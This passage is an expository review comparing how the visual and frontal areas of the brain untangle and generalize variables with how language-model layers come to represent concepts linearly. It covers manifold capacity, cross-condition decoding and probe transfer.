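According to the readout argument, the brain has a reason to put a variable into linear form shortly before using it. Research on vision describes how the variable gets into that form. No weighted sum of activity in the eye can tell one object from another in every position and pose, but a weighted sum of activity in IT cortex, at the end of the pathway for recognising objects, often can. Neuroscientists call this change untangling. Stage by stage, the visual system turns a code in which categories need a curved boundary into one in which a flat boundary separates them. If the layers of a language model untangle meanings as visual areas untangle objects, we should expect concepts to become linear with depth.

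### Why pixels leave objects tangled

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe object recognition as a geometric problem. About a million cells carry signals out of the eye, so each glimpse of a face is one point in a space with about a million axes, one for each cell. When the face turns, moves or changes size, the point moves. All the points that one object can produce form a continuous curved surface, called the object's manifold. To recognise the object, the brain has to separate its manifold from those of all other objects.

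A four-pixel image shows why a weighted sum of pixels can fail to separate two objects whose positions vary. The pixels form a ring, so the fourth is next to the first. Object A is two adjacent bright pixels, and object B is two bright pixels with a dark one between them. Writing 1 for bright and 0 for dark, A's possible images are 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001, and B's are 1010 and 0101. Each pixel is bright in half of A's images and half of B's, so any weighted sum of the pixels has the same average for both objects. If a threshold separated the objects, one average would be above it and the other below it, so no such threshold exists.

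Now add a stage of four units, each of which responds only when two particular neighbours are both bright:

$$h_i = \max(0,\; x_i + x_{i+1} - 1)$$

Every image of A activates exactly one of these units, and no image of B activates any. Adding up the four units' outputs therefore gives 1 for A and 0 for B. One layer of simple units has untangled the objects enough for a weighted sum with a threshold to separate them perfectly.

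The averaging argument applies to any two patterns of equal total brightness that can appear at every position on a ring. Real images have borders and backgrounds, but DiCarlo and Cox found the same difficulty when they rendered two faces at 120 by 120 pixels and mildly varied their pose, position, size and lighting. The two manifolds never crossed, but they were wound around each other like crumpled sheets of paper. The pixels contained enough information to tell the faces apart, but a flat boundary could not use it. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, stress that later visual areas can only reformat information about an object so that a weighted sum can extract it, and can't create new information about the object.

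### Evidence from IT cortex

DiCarlo and Cox cite an experiment that Hung, DiCarlo and others published in 2005 as evidence that IT has the untangled format. Linear classifiers could decide an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing, even though the object's position and size varied. Even the earliest IT spikes, about 125 milliseconds after the image appeared, were enough for robust recognition. More flexible, nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, so their success with IT was due to the format of the activity, not the power of the classifier.

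The V1 population in this comparison was simulated. The article's pictures of neatly separated manifolds in IT also come from simulated neurons, which DiCarlo and Cox designed to respond like IT neurons, so the pictures illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it.

In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared recordings from IT with recordings from V4, an earlier stage, and with artificial networks. They rendered 49 objects, seven from each of seven categories, in 40 images each, varying the position, size and pose and using a new background every time. Two macaques saw each of the 1,960 images for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from the same number of sites in IT and V4 as in the study by Majaj and colleagues. The researchers averaged the responses over 47 presentations of each image.

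A network has thousands of units and no biological noise, so a direct comparison with a small sample of neurons would favour the network. Cadieu and colleagues therefore used 80 recording sites or 80 network features at a time and added noise to the features to match the noise in IT. On their main measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best networks scored above 0.5 before the correction and no higher than 0.35 after it.

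IT clearly outperformed V4, as Majaj and colleagues also found. Models of the first two visual areas performed close to chance. All three deep networks beat V4, and one of them, Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 network, matched IT. A linear decoder fitted on 80% of the images and tested on the rest gave a similar ranking.

So a brain area and an artificial network arrived at similarly untangled codes for the same categories. But engineers had trained the networks on images with category labels, and the last step of such a network takes weighted sums of the features that Cadieu and colleagues tested, so training pushed those features towards a linear format. The result shows that an artificial network can match IT when its task requires linearly separable categories. It is much weaker evidence that networks untangle variables when their task doesn't require it.

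### When separability comes cheap

A flat boundary can separate two groups of points even when nothing meaningful distinguishes them. Suppose someone scatters P points at random in N dimensions and labels each one yes or no by tossing a coin. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the chance that a flat boundary through the origin separates the yeses from the noes is

$$\frac{1}{2^{P-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

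If there are no more points than dimensions, the chance of separation is 1. It is exactly one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and it falls quickly towards zero as more points are added. In 80 dimensions, separation is almost certain for 120 points, but the chance is one half for 160 points and only about 0.2% for 200.

Cadieu and colleagues fitted their linear decoder to 1,568 images using 80 sites, nearly ten times as many images as a flat boundary could be expected to separate by chance. Separation by chance is a much greater risk with language models. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a boundary could perfectly separate 2,000 sentences however they were labelled. Researchers guard against this by testing the decoder on new sentences, where a boundary fitted to random labels would do no better than chance.

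Even when a linear decoder works on new examples, its success may partly reflect the size and variety of the population, and may not show that learning has organised the population around the decoded variable. Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, use the example of two rings of points, one inside the other. No straight line separates the rings, but adding a third coordinate equal to $x^2 + y^2$ lifts the outer ring above the inner one, and a flat boundary then works for new points too. A population with many different nonlinear responses adds many such coordinates, and some will help decode variables that the system never needs. DiCarlo and Cox note that V1 has about a hundred times as many neurons as the eye has output cells, and suggest that this expansion helps with untangling.

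Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky introduced a more demanding measure in 2018, called manifold capacity. It treats all the activity patterns belonging to one category as a unit and assigns whole categories, not single points, at random to the two sides of a boundary. If P is the number of categories at which a flat boundary in N dimensions succeeds for about half of these assignments, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}$$

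or the number of separable categories per neuron. Suppose that each category has 50 examples. If the examples are scattered without any structure, separating P categories means separating 50P random points, which by Cover's result takes about 25P dimensions. The capacity is then 1/25, or 0.04. If the 50 examples of each category coincide, the capacity is 2. Real codes lie in between, and their capacity rises when the manifolds are smaller, have fewer dimensions, or have less correlated centres.

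### From objects to words

The argument is that successive stages of the visual system untangle objects, as do successive layers of vision networks, so the many layers of a language model should untangle linguistic concepts.

The input to a language model is quite different, though. An image reaches the eye as a pattern of light in which object identity is badly tangled. A language model starts by looking up a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary, so the word's identity is already easy to separate. It still has to work out what the word alone leaves open, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

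Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) made the first measurements of manifold capacity in transformers in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*. They studied BERT, which is trained mainly to guess hidden words from the words around them, as well as three related models and the first GPT. They sorted the activity at each layer by word, part of speech, type of named entity, semantic tag and depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, using 50 examples per category. If the activity had no structure, a flat boundary could separate about 31 such categories in BERT's 768 dimensions. Untrained networks stayed close to this lower bound.

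When the researchers hid the word, capacity rose from layer to layer for words, parts of speech, named entities and semantic tags, much as it does for objects in vision networks. The manifolds became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated. Capacity fell for grammatical depth, which is a number rather than a category. When the word was visible, the trend reversed. Word manifolds were easiest to separate at the start of the network and became more tangled in later layers. Part-of-speech manifolds also became more tangled, but more gradually.

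For words that can serve as at least three parts of speech, however, the capacity for part of speech rose with depth even when the word was visible. BERT thus seems to untangle information it has to infer, while information the input already supplies becomes somewhat less separable. This fits the analogy with vision, since the visual system has to infer object identity. It also limits the analogy, because a concept that follows directly from the choice of word may be linear from the first layer for reasons unrelated to untangling.

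Mamou and colleagues also found that the apparent trend depended on how much data the decoder was trained on. Accuracy rose with depth when they fitted linear classifiers for part of speech on 80% of the visible-word examples, but fell when they used only 10%. They suggest that accuracy can rise while capacity falls because BERT separates the different uses of each word while mixing up the words as a whole. With enough examples, a decoder can learn to use the separation within words.

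### Why language models peak in the middle

Linear decoding of objects in the visual system improves up to IT, but linear decoding in language models tends to peak in the middle layers. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives several examples. Probing and steering for sentiment peak in the middle layers and then decline. The accuracy of probes for places and dates levels off about halfway through the model. For a group of behaviours that includes refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Most of the clearly nonlinear codes in the survey were found in the last layer, although that is where theorists have the best mathematical reasons to expect linear ones.

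One explanation is that the last layers prepare a different variable, the choice of the next token, which has to be linear by the end. Sentiment and truthfulness matter there only insofar as they affect that choice. Mamou and colleagues found that, for ambiguous words, parts of speech were most untangled in BERT's middle layers. They suggest a similar explanation, that the last layer has to predict the word itself, which may tangle its different uses again. Their fine-tuning experiment supports this, because after they trained BERT to label parts of speech, the capacity for parts of speech rose with depth on visible words as well.

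The two profiles may also conflict less than they seem to. IT is the top of the ventral stream, but many synapses lie between it and the muscles that carry out a response, so recordings that stop at IT miss the stages of choosing and producing an action. If IT corresponds to the middle of a language model, the brain evidence would predict a peak in the middle, followed by a decline as the system turns what it has recognised into a response. But there is no agreed way to match brain areas with layers, and anyone free to choose the match can make almost any profile fit.

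The number of dimensions that the activity occupies may matter too, because a code with more dimensions generally leaves more room for flat boundaries. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activity varies along about 20 to 22 dimensions in the middle layers and only 11 to 15 in the final ones. These figures can't be used directly as Cover's N, though, because they count the directions in which one can move along a possibly curved surface, and even a one-dimensional curve can bend through many axes.

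Lee and colleagues also mention Skean and colleagues (2025), who use information theory, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers often give better representations than the last one. But a better representation isn't necessarily more linear, and Lee and colleagues still list the link between depth and linearity as an open problem. For now, the untangling argument supports expecting a concept to be linear in some layer, but it can't be used to predict which layer to probe.

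### Hard images take longer

Because recognition is so fast, DiCarlo and Cox argued that the first wave of activity through the ventral stream could untangle an object in a glimpse, without signals travelling all the way back to V1 and up again. Later recordings showed that this first wave isn't enough for every image. Neuroscientists tested 1,320 images on people, monkeys and AlexNet, an eight-layer network and one of the three in Cadieu and colleagues' comparison. They picked out 266 hard images, on which monkeys did much better than the network, and 149 control images, on which the two did about equally well.

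They then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys and fitted linear decoders to each 10-millisecond slice of activity. For each image, they noted when the decoder became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for hard ones. IT neurons began to respond equally early to both kinds, so a slower signal did not cause the delay. AlexNet's features predicted about 44% of the explainable variation in early IT activity but less than 20% later, when the decoder matched the monkeys' accuracy on many hard images.

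The researchers attributed the extra time to recurrence, loops in which neurons send signals back to their own area or to earlier ones. Showing a scrambled picture straight after the image, which should disrupt such loops, harmed performance more on hard images than on control images when the image had been visible only briefly. The evidence is indirect, since they did not switch off any particular loop, but it shows that a linear format can result from further computation after the first wave of signals arrives.

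A transformer's signals don't loop while it processes a token, but extra layers can have a similar effect. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late IT activity better than AlexNet and other eight-layer networks. A language model can also gain extra steps by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. If the parallel holds, a probe may fail on a difficult question because the model hasn't finished processing it.

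The decoders also changed over time. One fitted to early activity, about 100 to 130 milliseconds after the image appeared, didn't work on late activity. Object identity was linearly decodable in both periods, but along different directions.

### What happens to the other variables

An object's identity can be untangled whether or not information about its position, size and pose is kept. In the four-pixel example, a different unit responds to object A at each position, so you can tell A's position from the four units. If the next stage keeps only their sum, it still separates A from B but loses A's position. A linear decoder would identify the object perfectly at both stages.

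DiCarlo and Cox describe the same choice for IT. They argue that IT flattens the objects' manifolds and lines them up, so that one weighted sum can extract identity and another can extract pose. In the textbook ideal, each neuron instead responds to its preferred object regardless of view, which collapses the object's manifold to a point and discards everything but identity. As evidence for flattening, they note that real IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in an object's position and size. But they used simulated neurons to show that a decoder could recover pose from such a code.

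Whether the manifolds line up matters for the linear representation hypothesis because, if they do, going from one object to another moves activity in the same direction at every pose, as changing the shape did in the earlier toy system when k was zero. Li and Wang distinguish two ways to untangle manifolds, flattening them and spreading them out in more dimensions. The second can separate objects without lining up their manifolds, so good decoding of objects from IT doesn't establish that objects have constant directions there.

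Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked what happens to variables that a language model needs at one moment but not the next. They gave Ministral 3 8B, a small reasoning model, 256 nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", the largest of which had 31 operations. When the model worked through the operations one at a time in writing, it got 99% of the final answers right, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

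With 256 expressions and thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary could have separated the examples however they were labelled. Chun and colleagues therefore measured how few random dimensions were enough to separate expressions in which a given operation came out true from those in which it came out false. Capacity, which is higher when fewer dimensions are needed, rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, fell almost to chance level, and rose again, less strongly, when the model used that result in a later operation. The rise began in the middle layers and spread to the rest. Linear probes showed little of this change, since their accuracy stayed above 90% while the model carried out the next two operations.

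The second rise also occurred when the researchers stopped the model from writing the earlier results again, so the model wasn't merely preparing to repeat them. They found the same pattern in a few other models, and in a task where the model had to extract facts about an applicant from a paragraph and check them against rules. All the models were fairly small, and every task had a fixed structure.

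This is the closest parallel so far to untangling in the visual system, and it fits the readout argument because the model makes a result easy to separate around the time it uses that result. But capacity, like probe accuracy, doesn't show that later layers rely on the separation.

When the model combined two earlier results, it represented the left one along one direction and the right one along another, and both directions stayed much the same across operations. While the model was still working out a result, the direction that separated true from false differed between operations, and it changed again when the model later recalled the result. Chun and colleagues take the stable directions as a sign that the model applies the same rule each time it combines two results. That would explain why the inputs need fixed directions, since the same weights have to process them in every operation.

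## The argument from generalization across contexts

The third argument from the brain concerns a stronger property than decodability, namely that a concept keeps its direction when the context changes. Of the properties neuroscientists measure, this one is closest to the linear representation hypothesis. It matters in a language model because a layer applies the same weights to every text. If the past tense had one direction in recipes and another in contracts, a weighted sum that detected it in recipes could fail in contracts. Engineers also rely on this property when they fit a probe for deception on one kind of conversation and use it on another.

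### How to measure it

An ordinary decoding test splits the recordings at random, so the decoder has had examples of every condition on which the experimenter tests it. A cross-condition test holds out whole conditions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used such a test in an experiment with eight conditions, which differed in three yes-or-no variables: the context, the reward and the correct action. For context, the procedure is as follows:

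1. Sort the conditions into the four that belong to context 1 and the four that belong to context 2.
2. Set aside one condition from each group.
3. Fit a linear decoder for context on the other six.
4. Test it on the two conditions set aside.
5. Repeat this for all 16 choices of the two conditions and average the results.

A score of 50% is chance. Bernardi and colleagues also measured parallelism directly. They paired each condition in one context with a condition in the other, took the vector between the average activities of each pair, and averaged the cosines between the four vectors. To avoid assuming which pairing was right, they tried all 24 and kept the highest average. Choosing the maximum raises the score even for meaningless data, so they did the same with shuffled data for comparison.

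Whether a decoder's score is significant depends on the null model it is compared with. The simplest null model shuffles the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron. This destroys nearly all the information in the population, so scores stay close to 50%, and even a small departure looks significant. But a population may respond differently to every condition without any structure that reflects context. Each held-out condition then falls clearly on one side of the decoder's boundary, and sometimes both fall on the correct side by luck. Bernardi and colleagues therefore built a second null model, which moves the average activity for each condition to a random place but preserves the overall spread and much of the shape of the noise. Its scores also average 50% but vary more. The researchers described a variable as in an "abstract format" only if its score differed significantly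 from the scores these random arrangements produce.

### From parallelism to errors

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how often a probe errs in a new context. Suppose we fit a probe for shape on red pictures and use it on blue ones. Let u be the vector between the average activities for the two shapes in blue, and let α be the parallelism between the shape directions in red and in blue. Measured along the probe's direction, the two blue averages are ‖u‖α apart. If the threshold lies midway between them, each is half that distance from it. If the noise along the probe is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the error rate is

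$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\|u\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The ratio ‖u‖/2σ expresses how well separated the two shapes are in the new context.

| Parallelism α | Error at ‖u‖/2σ = 1 | Error at ‖u‖/2σ = 2 | Error at ‖u‖/2σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 12% | 0.8% |
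| 0.3 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.6 | 73% | 88% | 99% |

The same 12% error rate can result from directions with a cosine of 0.6 or, if the shapes are twice as far apart, a cosine of only 0.3. A probe can therefore transfer well even if the concept has different directions in the two contexts, so it is worth measuring parallelism too.

The difference is especially important for steering. At α = 0.3, adding the red shape vector to the response to a blue picture moves activity by 30% of the vector's length along the blue shape direction and by 95% perpendicular to that direction. So a probe can work in a new context where adding the same vector would be a poor way to change the concept.

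The formula also assumes that the threshold has been moved to the midpoint for the new context. Suppose the directions are identical and ‖u‖/2σ is 2, but blue objects all shift activity by 2σ along the probe. With the old threshold, the mean activity for one shape is then on the boundary, and the overall error rises from 2% to about 25%. Bernardi and colleagues similarly warn that parallel directions may fail to generalize if the directions of different variables are not at right angles.

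Negative parallelism occurs in real recordings. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder fitted to tell from hippocampal activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 73% when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen and 32% for the prey the person had not chosen, both far from the scores on shuffled data. A score well below 50% means that the population distinguished left from right along a related axis, but in the opposite direction.

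### Monkeys that inferred a hidden context

In the experiment by Bernardi and colleagues, a monkey saw one of four fractal images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a reward for only two of the four images. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. Every image now required the opposite action, and whether a correct response earned a reward also changed for two of them. In the trials the researchers analysed, nothing on the screen showed which set of rules applied.

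The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong. But once they had experienced the new rules with one or more images, they did better than chance on the first appearance of each remaining image, because they had inferred that all the rules had changed.

The researchers recorded from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal area. They tested all 35 ways to divide the eight conditions into two groups of four, including the divisions by context, reward and action.

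The first analysis used activity from just before the monkeys could respond to a new image, when the neurons still carried information about the previous trial. An ordinary linear decoder recovered most of the 35 divisions in every area, but very few passed the cross-condition test. Context and reward passed in all three areas. Action passed in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could recover it there.

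Context provides the clearest comparison. Before the image appeared, an ordinary decoder recovered context from the anterior cingulate with about 90% accuracy, and the cross-condition score was about 80%. After the image appeared, ordinary decoding was about equally accurate in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but the cross-condition score was at chance, although context had passed the cross-condition test in that area less than a second earlier. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the neurons may stop coding context separately because they have to combine it with the image to choose an action, but the decision was too fast for them to test this.

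The cross-condition score for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower on error trials than on correct trials. Ordinary decoding accuracy was also lower, by 5 to 7 points on average, but this difference was not significant and the estimates were about three times as uncertain. The data are therefore compatible with similar declines in both measures, and do not clearly show that the monkeys relied on the constant direction rather than merely on the presence of the information.

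The monkeys had practised all of the held-out conditions many times, so these conditions were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a decoder's ability to generalize is a good proxy for an animal's ability to cope with something new. They acknowledge that an animal could make the same inferences by memorising a large table of possible sequences of trials, without representing context in an abstract format.

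### How the geometry comes with learning

The monkeys were fully trained before the recordings began, so the experiment could not show how the constant direction arose. Researchers studied this in 17 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical monitoring. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's own account of the work, describes a similar task in which the correct response to each image (left or right) and the reward (5 or 25 cents) depended on a hidden context. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas.

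When people performed the inference correctly, their hippocampal neurons represented the hidden context, and both the context and the images passed the cross-condition test. This structure was missing when they did not perform it correctly. The effect appeared only in the hippocampus, although in monkeys context had constant directions in frontal areas too. Because the recorded neurons were divided among six areas, the failure to find the effect elsewhere is weaker evidence than the positive result in the hippocampus.

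People acquired the same geometry whether they learned the rules by trial and error or from verbal instructions, so long training on the task is not always necessary. This matters for language models because they can follow a new rule from a prompt without any change to their weights. A comparable test on a model would measure the directions for a hidden context before and after adding an explanation of the rule to the prompt.

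Other experiments compared neural representations across different stimuli or layouts. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned a task in which two pairs of colours indicated the same two contexts. At first, a neuron's preference for one context with the first pair did not predict its preference with the second (r = −0.15). After learning, it did (r = 0.37), and a context decoder fitted on one pair worked on the other. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Samborska, Butler and colleagues trained mice on a series of problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex kept similar representations from one problem to the next.

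The stimuli in the monkey experiment stayed the same while the geometry changed, so constant directions are unlikely to be just a by-product of the stimuli. These results also suggest that the directions become constant when the subject has learned that different situations require the same distinction.

### The tradeoff between generalization and separability

Constant directions restrict what a weighted sum can extract, and the restriction is more severe with three variables than it was with shape and colour. Suppose the eight conditions sat at the corners of a rectangular box whose three dimensions were context, reward and action. Each variable would keep the same direction in every condition, but a flat boundary could perfectly separate only 7 of the 35 divisions.

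Neuroscientists emphasised the opposite advantage in an earlier experiment on the prefrontal cortex. They analysed 237 neurons in two monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. There were four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second, and two kinds of memory test, which makes 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to combinations of these variables. One, for example, responded when a certain object came first, and more strongly during one kind of test than the other.

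There are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign a yes or no to each of 24 conditions. The researchers estimated, by extrapolating to larger populations of neurons with the same statistics, that a linear decoder could produce nearly all of them. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable would allow fewer than 256 assignments. Nonlinear mixed selectivity increases the number of dimensions the activity occupies, which lets the next stage read out far more distinctions.

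When the monkeys misremembered the objects, the number of dimensions fell, though a decoder could still identify both objects. The researchers traced the fall to the part of each neuron's response that depended on combinations. Mistakes therefore accompanied a loss of mixing in this experiment, but a loss of generalization in the one by Bernardi and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because the tasks and measures differed, but they don't show that the brain favours constant directions in general.

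Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) study a related conflict in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*. But they use "generalization" to mean responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input, which is a weaker requirement than generalizing to a new context.

How severe the tradeoff is depends on the noise. In the earlier toy system of shapes and colours, k set how strongly the population responded to the combination. We can calculate two error rates for each k, one for a shape probe moved from red to blue and one for a decoder that has to separate red circles and blue squares from the other two pictures. With noise of 0.5 in every direction, they are:

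| k | Parallelism | Error of the shape probe in the new colour | Error of the decoder for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 3% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 9% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 24% | 7% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |

An ordinary shape decoder fitted on both colours would have an error rate of 2% in every row. With half the noise, k = 0.5 gives error rates of 0.4% and 2%, so a system with little noise can have most of both advantages.

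Bernardi and colleagues found such a compromise in their monkeys. They simulated a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides until context, reward and action generalized as well as in the recordings. They then measured a linear decoder's average accuracy over all 35 divisions. In the recordings, this average was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image and about 0.88 after it, significantly higher than in the simulated boxes. The brain's directions for these variables were therefore similar enough across conditions to support generalization, but not identical. If we take the brain as a guide to language models, we should expect approximate parallelism there too, and the strict version of the hypothesis, which requires a cosine of 1, would go beyond the evidence.

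### Networks trained on many tasks

So far the argument is an analogy between animals, which represent a distinction they reuse along a constant direction, and language models, which may do the same. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, suggest a possible cause by showing how this geometry can arise in artificial networks.

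The simulation started with five hidden variables, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry. A first network scrambled these into an input that spanned nearly 200 dimensions, with only about 4% of the units active for any one stimulus. A classifier fitted on one half of the variables' range did poorly on the other half, so the input did not encode the variables along constant directions.

They then trained a second network to perform several yes-or-no tasks on this input at once. Each task split the space of the five hidden variables with a random flat boundary, so the right answer usually depended on several variables together. With one task, the activity in the last hidden layer collapsed onto a line that encoded little more than the answer. With two tasks, the activity lay on a plane, where two combinations of the hidden variables each had a constant direction. With at least as many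 tasks as hidden variables, the representation became fully abstract, and decoders fitted in one region worked in the others.

It makes sense that the threshold is the number of variables, because each task depends on only one direction in the space of hidden variables. With five variables, four tasks involve at most four directions, so training doesn't require the network to preserve the fifth. Five tasks with random boundaries involve all five directions.

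Johnston and Fusi report that the result also holds with reinforcement learning, and when most of the tasks have little to do with the hidden variables. But all the relevant tasks were simple functions of the same few variables. In a second paper, *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, they studied tasks whose rules change with the context and found that networks develop modular representations, in which different parts of the code serve different contexts. Training on many tasks therefore produces constant directions only if the tasks use the variables in a similar way.

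Bernardi and colleagues showed in a smaller experiment that training determines which variables become abstract. They trained a network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. In the last hidden layer, a linear decoder could recover all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups almost perfectly, but only the two splits that the network was trained to report passed the cross-condition test.

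These networks contain no living tissue, so the proposed cause can exist outside the brain. We can also test it by changing the number of tasks and observing the geometry, which would be very hard to do with animals. Whether it applies to a language model then depends on whether training requires the model to use the same concept for many purposes. The brain recordings show that constant directions can arise in a complicated natural system, but the reason to expect them in a model comes from the proposed cause.

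### From eight conditions to ordinary text

The experiments on monkeys and people used a few yes-or-no variables, and the subjects saw each combination many times. A language model must handle thousands of concepts. Some of these nearly always appear together, while other combinations are so rare that they may never appear in the training data.

Parallelism is hard to measure when some combinations of concepts are more common than others, because the measured directions then mix several concepts. Suppose a model has one constant direction for French versus English and another, at right angles and of equal strength, for legal versus everyday topics. In one collection of texts, 90% of the French documents are legal but only 10% of the English ones are. In another, the proportions are reversed. Subtracting the average English activity from the average French activity in each collection gives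 two differences that both include a large share of the legal direction, with opposite signs. The cosine between them is only 0.22, although the true parallelism is 1. If both collections had the same imbalance, the cosine would be 1, but each difference would still be a poor estimate of the French direction. Researchers can avoid this problem by balancing the combinations or by comparing texts that differ in only one concept.

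Researchers who study a language model cannot repeat the exhaustive search that Bernardi and colleagues carried out, because even five yes-or-no concepts have 32 combinations, which can be divided into two equal groups in about 300 million ways. They therefore have to choose which concepts to test.

Statistically significant generalization is also easier to find in a model than useful generalization. Random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions overlap so little that a parallelism of 0.1 would be far above chance. Yet by the formula of Yang, Saxe and Latham, with ‖u‖/2σ = 2, a probe moved between two such contexts would still be wrong 42% of the time. The true chance level is probably higher, because real activity is not spread evenly over all dimensions, but a significant result can still be too weak to be useful. Engineers need to know how large the generalization is, and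 the brain studies mostly test whether it exceeds chance.

### Which concepts should have parallel directions

If reuse makes directions constant, we should expect high parallelism for concepts that a model has to apply in the same way in many contexts. Grammatical number is a good candidate, since the number of the subject affects the verb in much the same way in recipes, contracts and novels. The language of a text is another, because it affects almost every word that follows.

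Parallelism should be weaker for concepts tied to one context. Whether a player may still castle matters in descriptions of chess games and almost nowhere else, so a model gains little by giving it a direction that would also work in other kinds of text. Parallelism should also be weaker for concepts whose consequences depend on the context. "Sick" is praise in some conversations and a complaint in others, and a model that has to combine the word with its setting may need a mixed code, as the monkeys seemed to when they combined an image with the hidden rules. Within one model, a concept should be more parallel in layers that carry it for general use than in layers that combine it with something else.

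Braun's finding that some behaviours are much easier to steer than others fits this pattern loosely, but he did not measure how widely the model reused each one. A proper test would measure reuse independently of the geometry, for example by counting the kinds of text in which a concept changes the model's predictions, and then check whether more widely used concepts have more parallel directions. It would also need to control for how often each concept occurs, since common concepts may be easier to learn for other reasons. If widely and narrowly used concepts were equally parallel after that correction, reuse would not explain why their directions are parallel.

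## Whether learning rules, objectives and noise carry over

Reuse may cause constant directions in both brains and language models. Researchers have proposed other causes, including how a system learns, what it learns to do, how much energy its activity uses, and how noisy that activity is. We have to check whether each of these causes is present in both systems.

### Learning to predict the next word

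A language model computes a final vector for the text so far and has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by the inner product of the final vector and that token's output vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Training reduces the cross-entropy error, which raises the probability of the token that came next.

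In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked whether this objective is enough to make a model represent concepts linearly. In their simplified language, each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some concepts while leaving others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

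They found two routes to linearity. One depends only on the model getting the probabilities right. If f is the final vector of a context and g is the output vector of a token, the softmax gives

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king})}{p(\text{queen})} = f\cdot(g_{\text{king}} - g_{\text{queen}})$$

because the total cancels. Suppose the odds of male to female are the same for royalty as for commoners, in every context that leaves gender open. Then king minus queen has the same inner product as man minus woman with every such f, so the two differences must be identical in all the directions that those contexts span. The condition is strict, however. It holds if all concepts are statistically independent, which in real text they are not.

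The other route concerns contexts that settle the concept. If the text has established that the person is a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero, and a softmax can only approach zero by making the difference in scores grow without limit. Let v be the output vector for "queen" minus that for "king", w₁ the final vector of a context that settles on female, and w₀ that of one that settles on male. Training has to make w₁·v very large and w₀·v very negative. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every number in the direction that reduces the error fastest, can change v only by adding some of w₁ and subtracting some of w₀. After enough steps, the starting value of v is negligible and

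$$v \approx a\,w_1 - b\,w_0$$

An earlier result about gradient descent shows that the ratio of a to b approaches a fixed value. Training adds the same two vectors to "woman" minus "man", so that difference ends up pointing in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues proved that the cosine between any two such differences tends to 1, although they analysed only this part of the training problem.

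In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between output-vector differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. This consistency depended on the variety of training contexts. A model trained only on contexts that settled the first two of three concepts together had the same direction for the second concept whichever value the third took, but a different direction for each value of the first.

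They also tested Llama 2-7B on sentences in pairs of languages. As they had predicted, the average difference between the final vectors of French and Spanish sentences aligned best with the output-vector differences for the same two languages. The cosines were lower than in the simulations, however. They suggest that natural language is more complicated than their model and that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

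These results concern the last layer. The mathematical model gives each context a vector that training can adjust freely, with no intermediate layers to compute it, so the results don't explain linear concepts in the middle layers. They also don't depend on anything known about the brain, which has no established counterpart to a softmax over a vocabulary.

### How parallel the directions become

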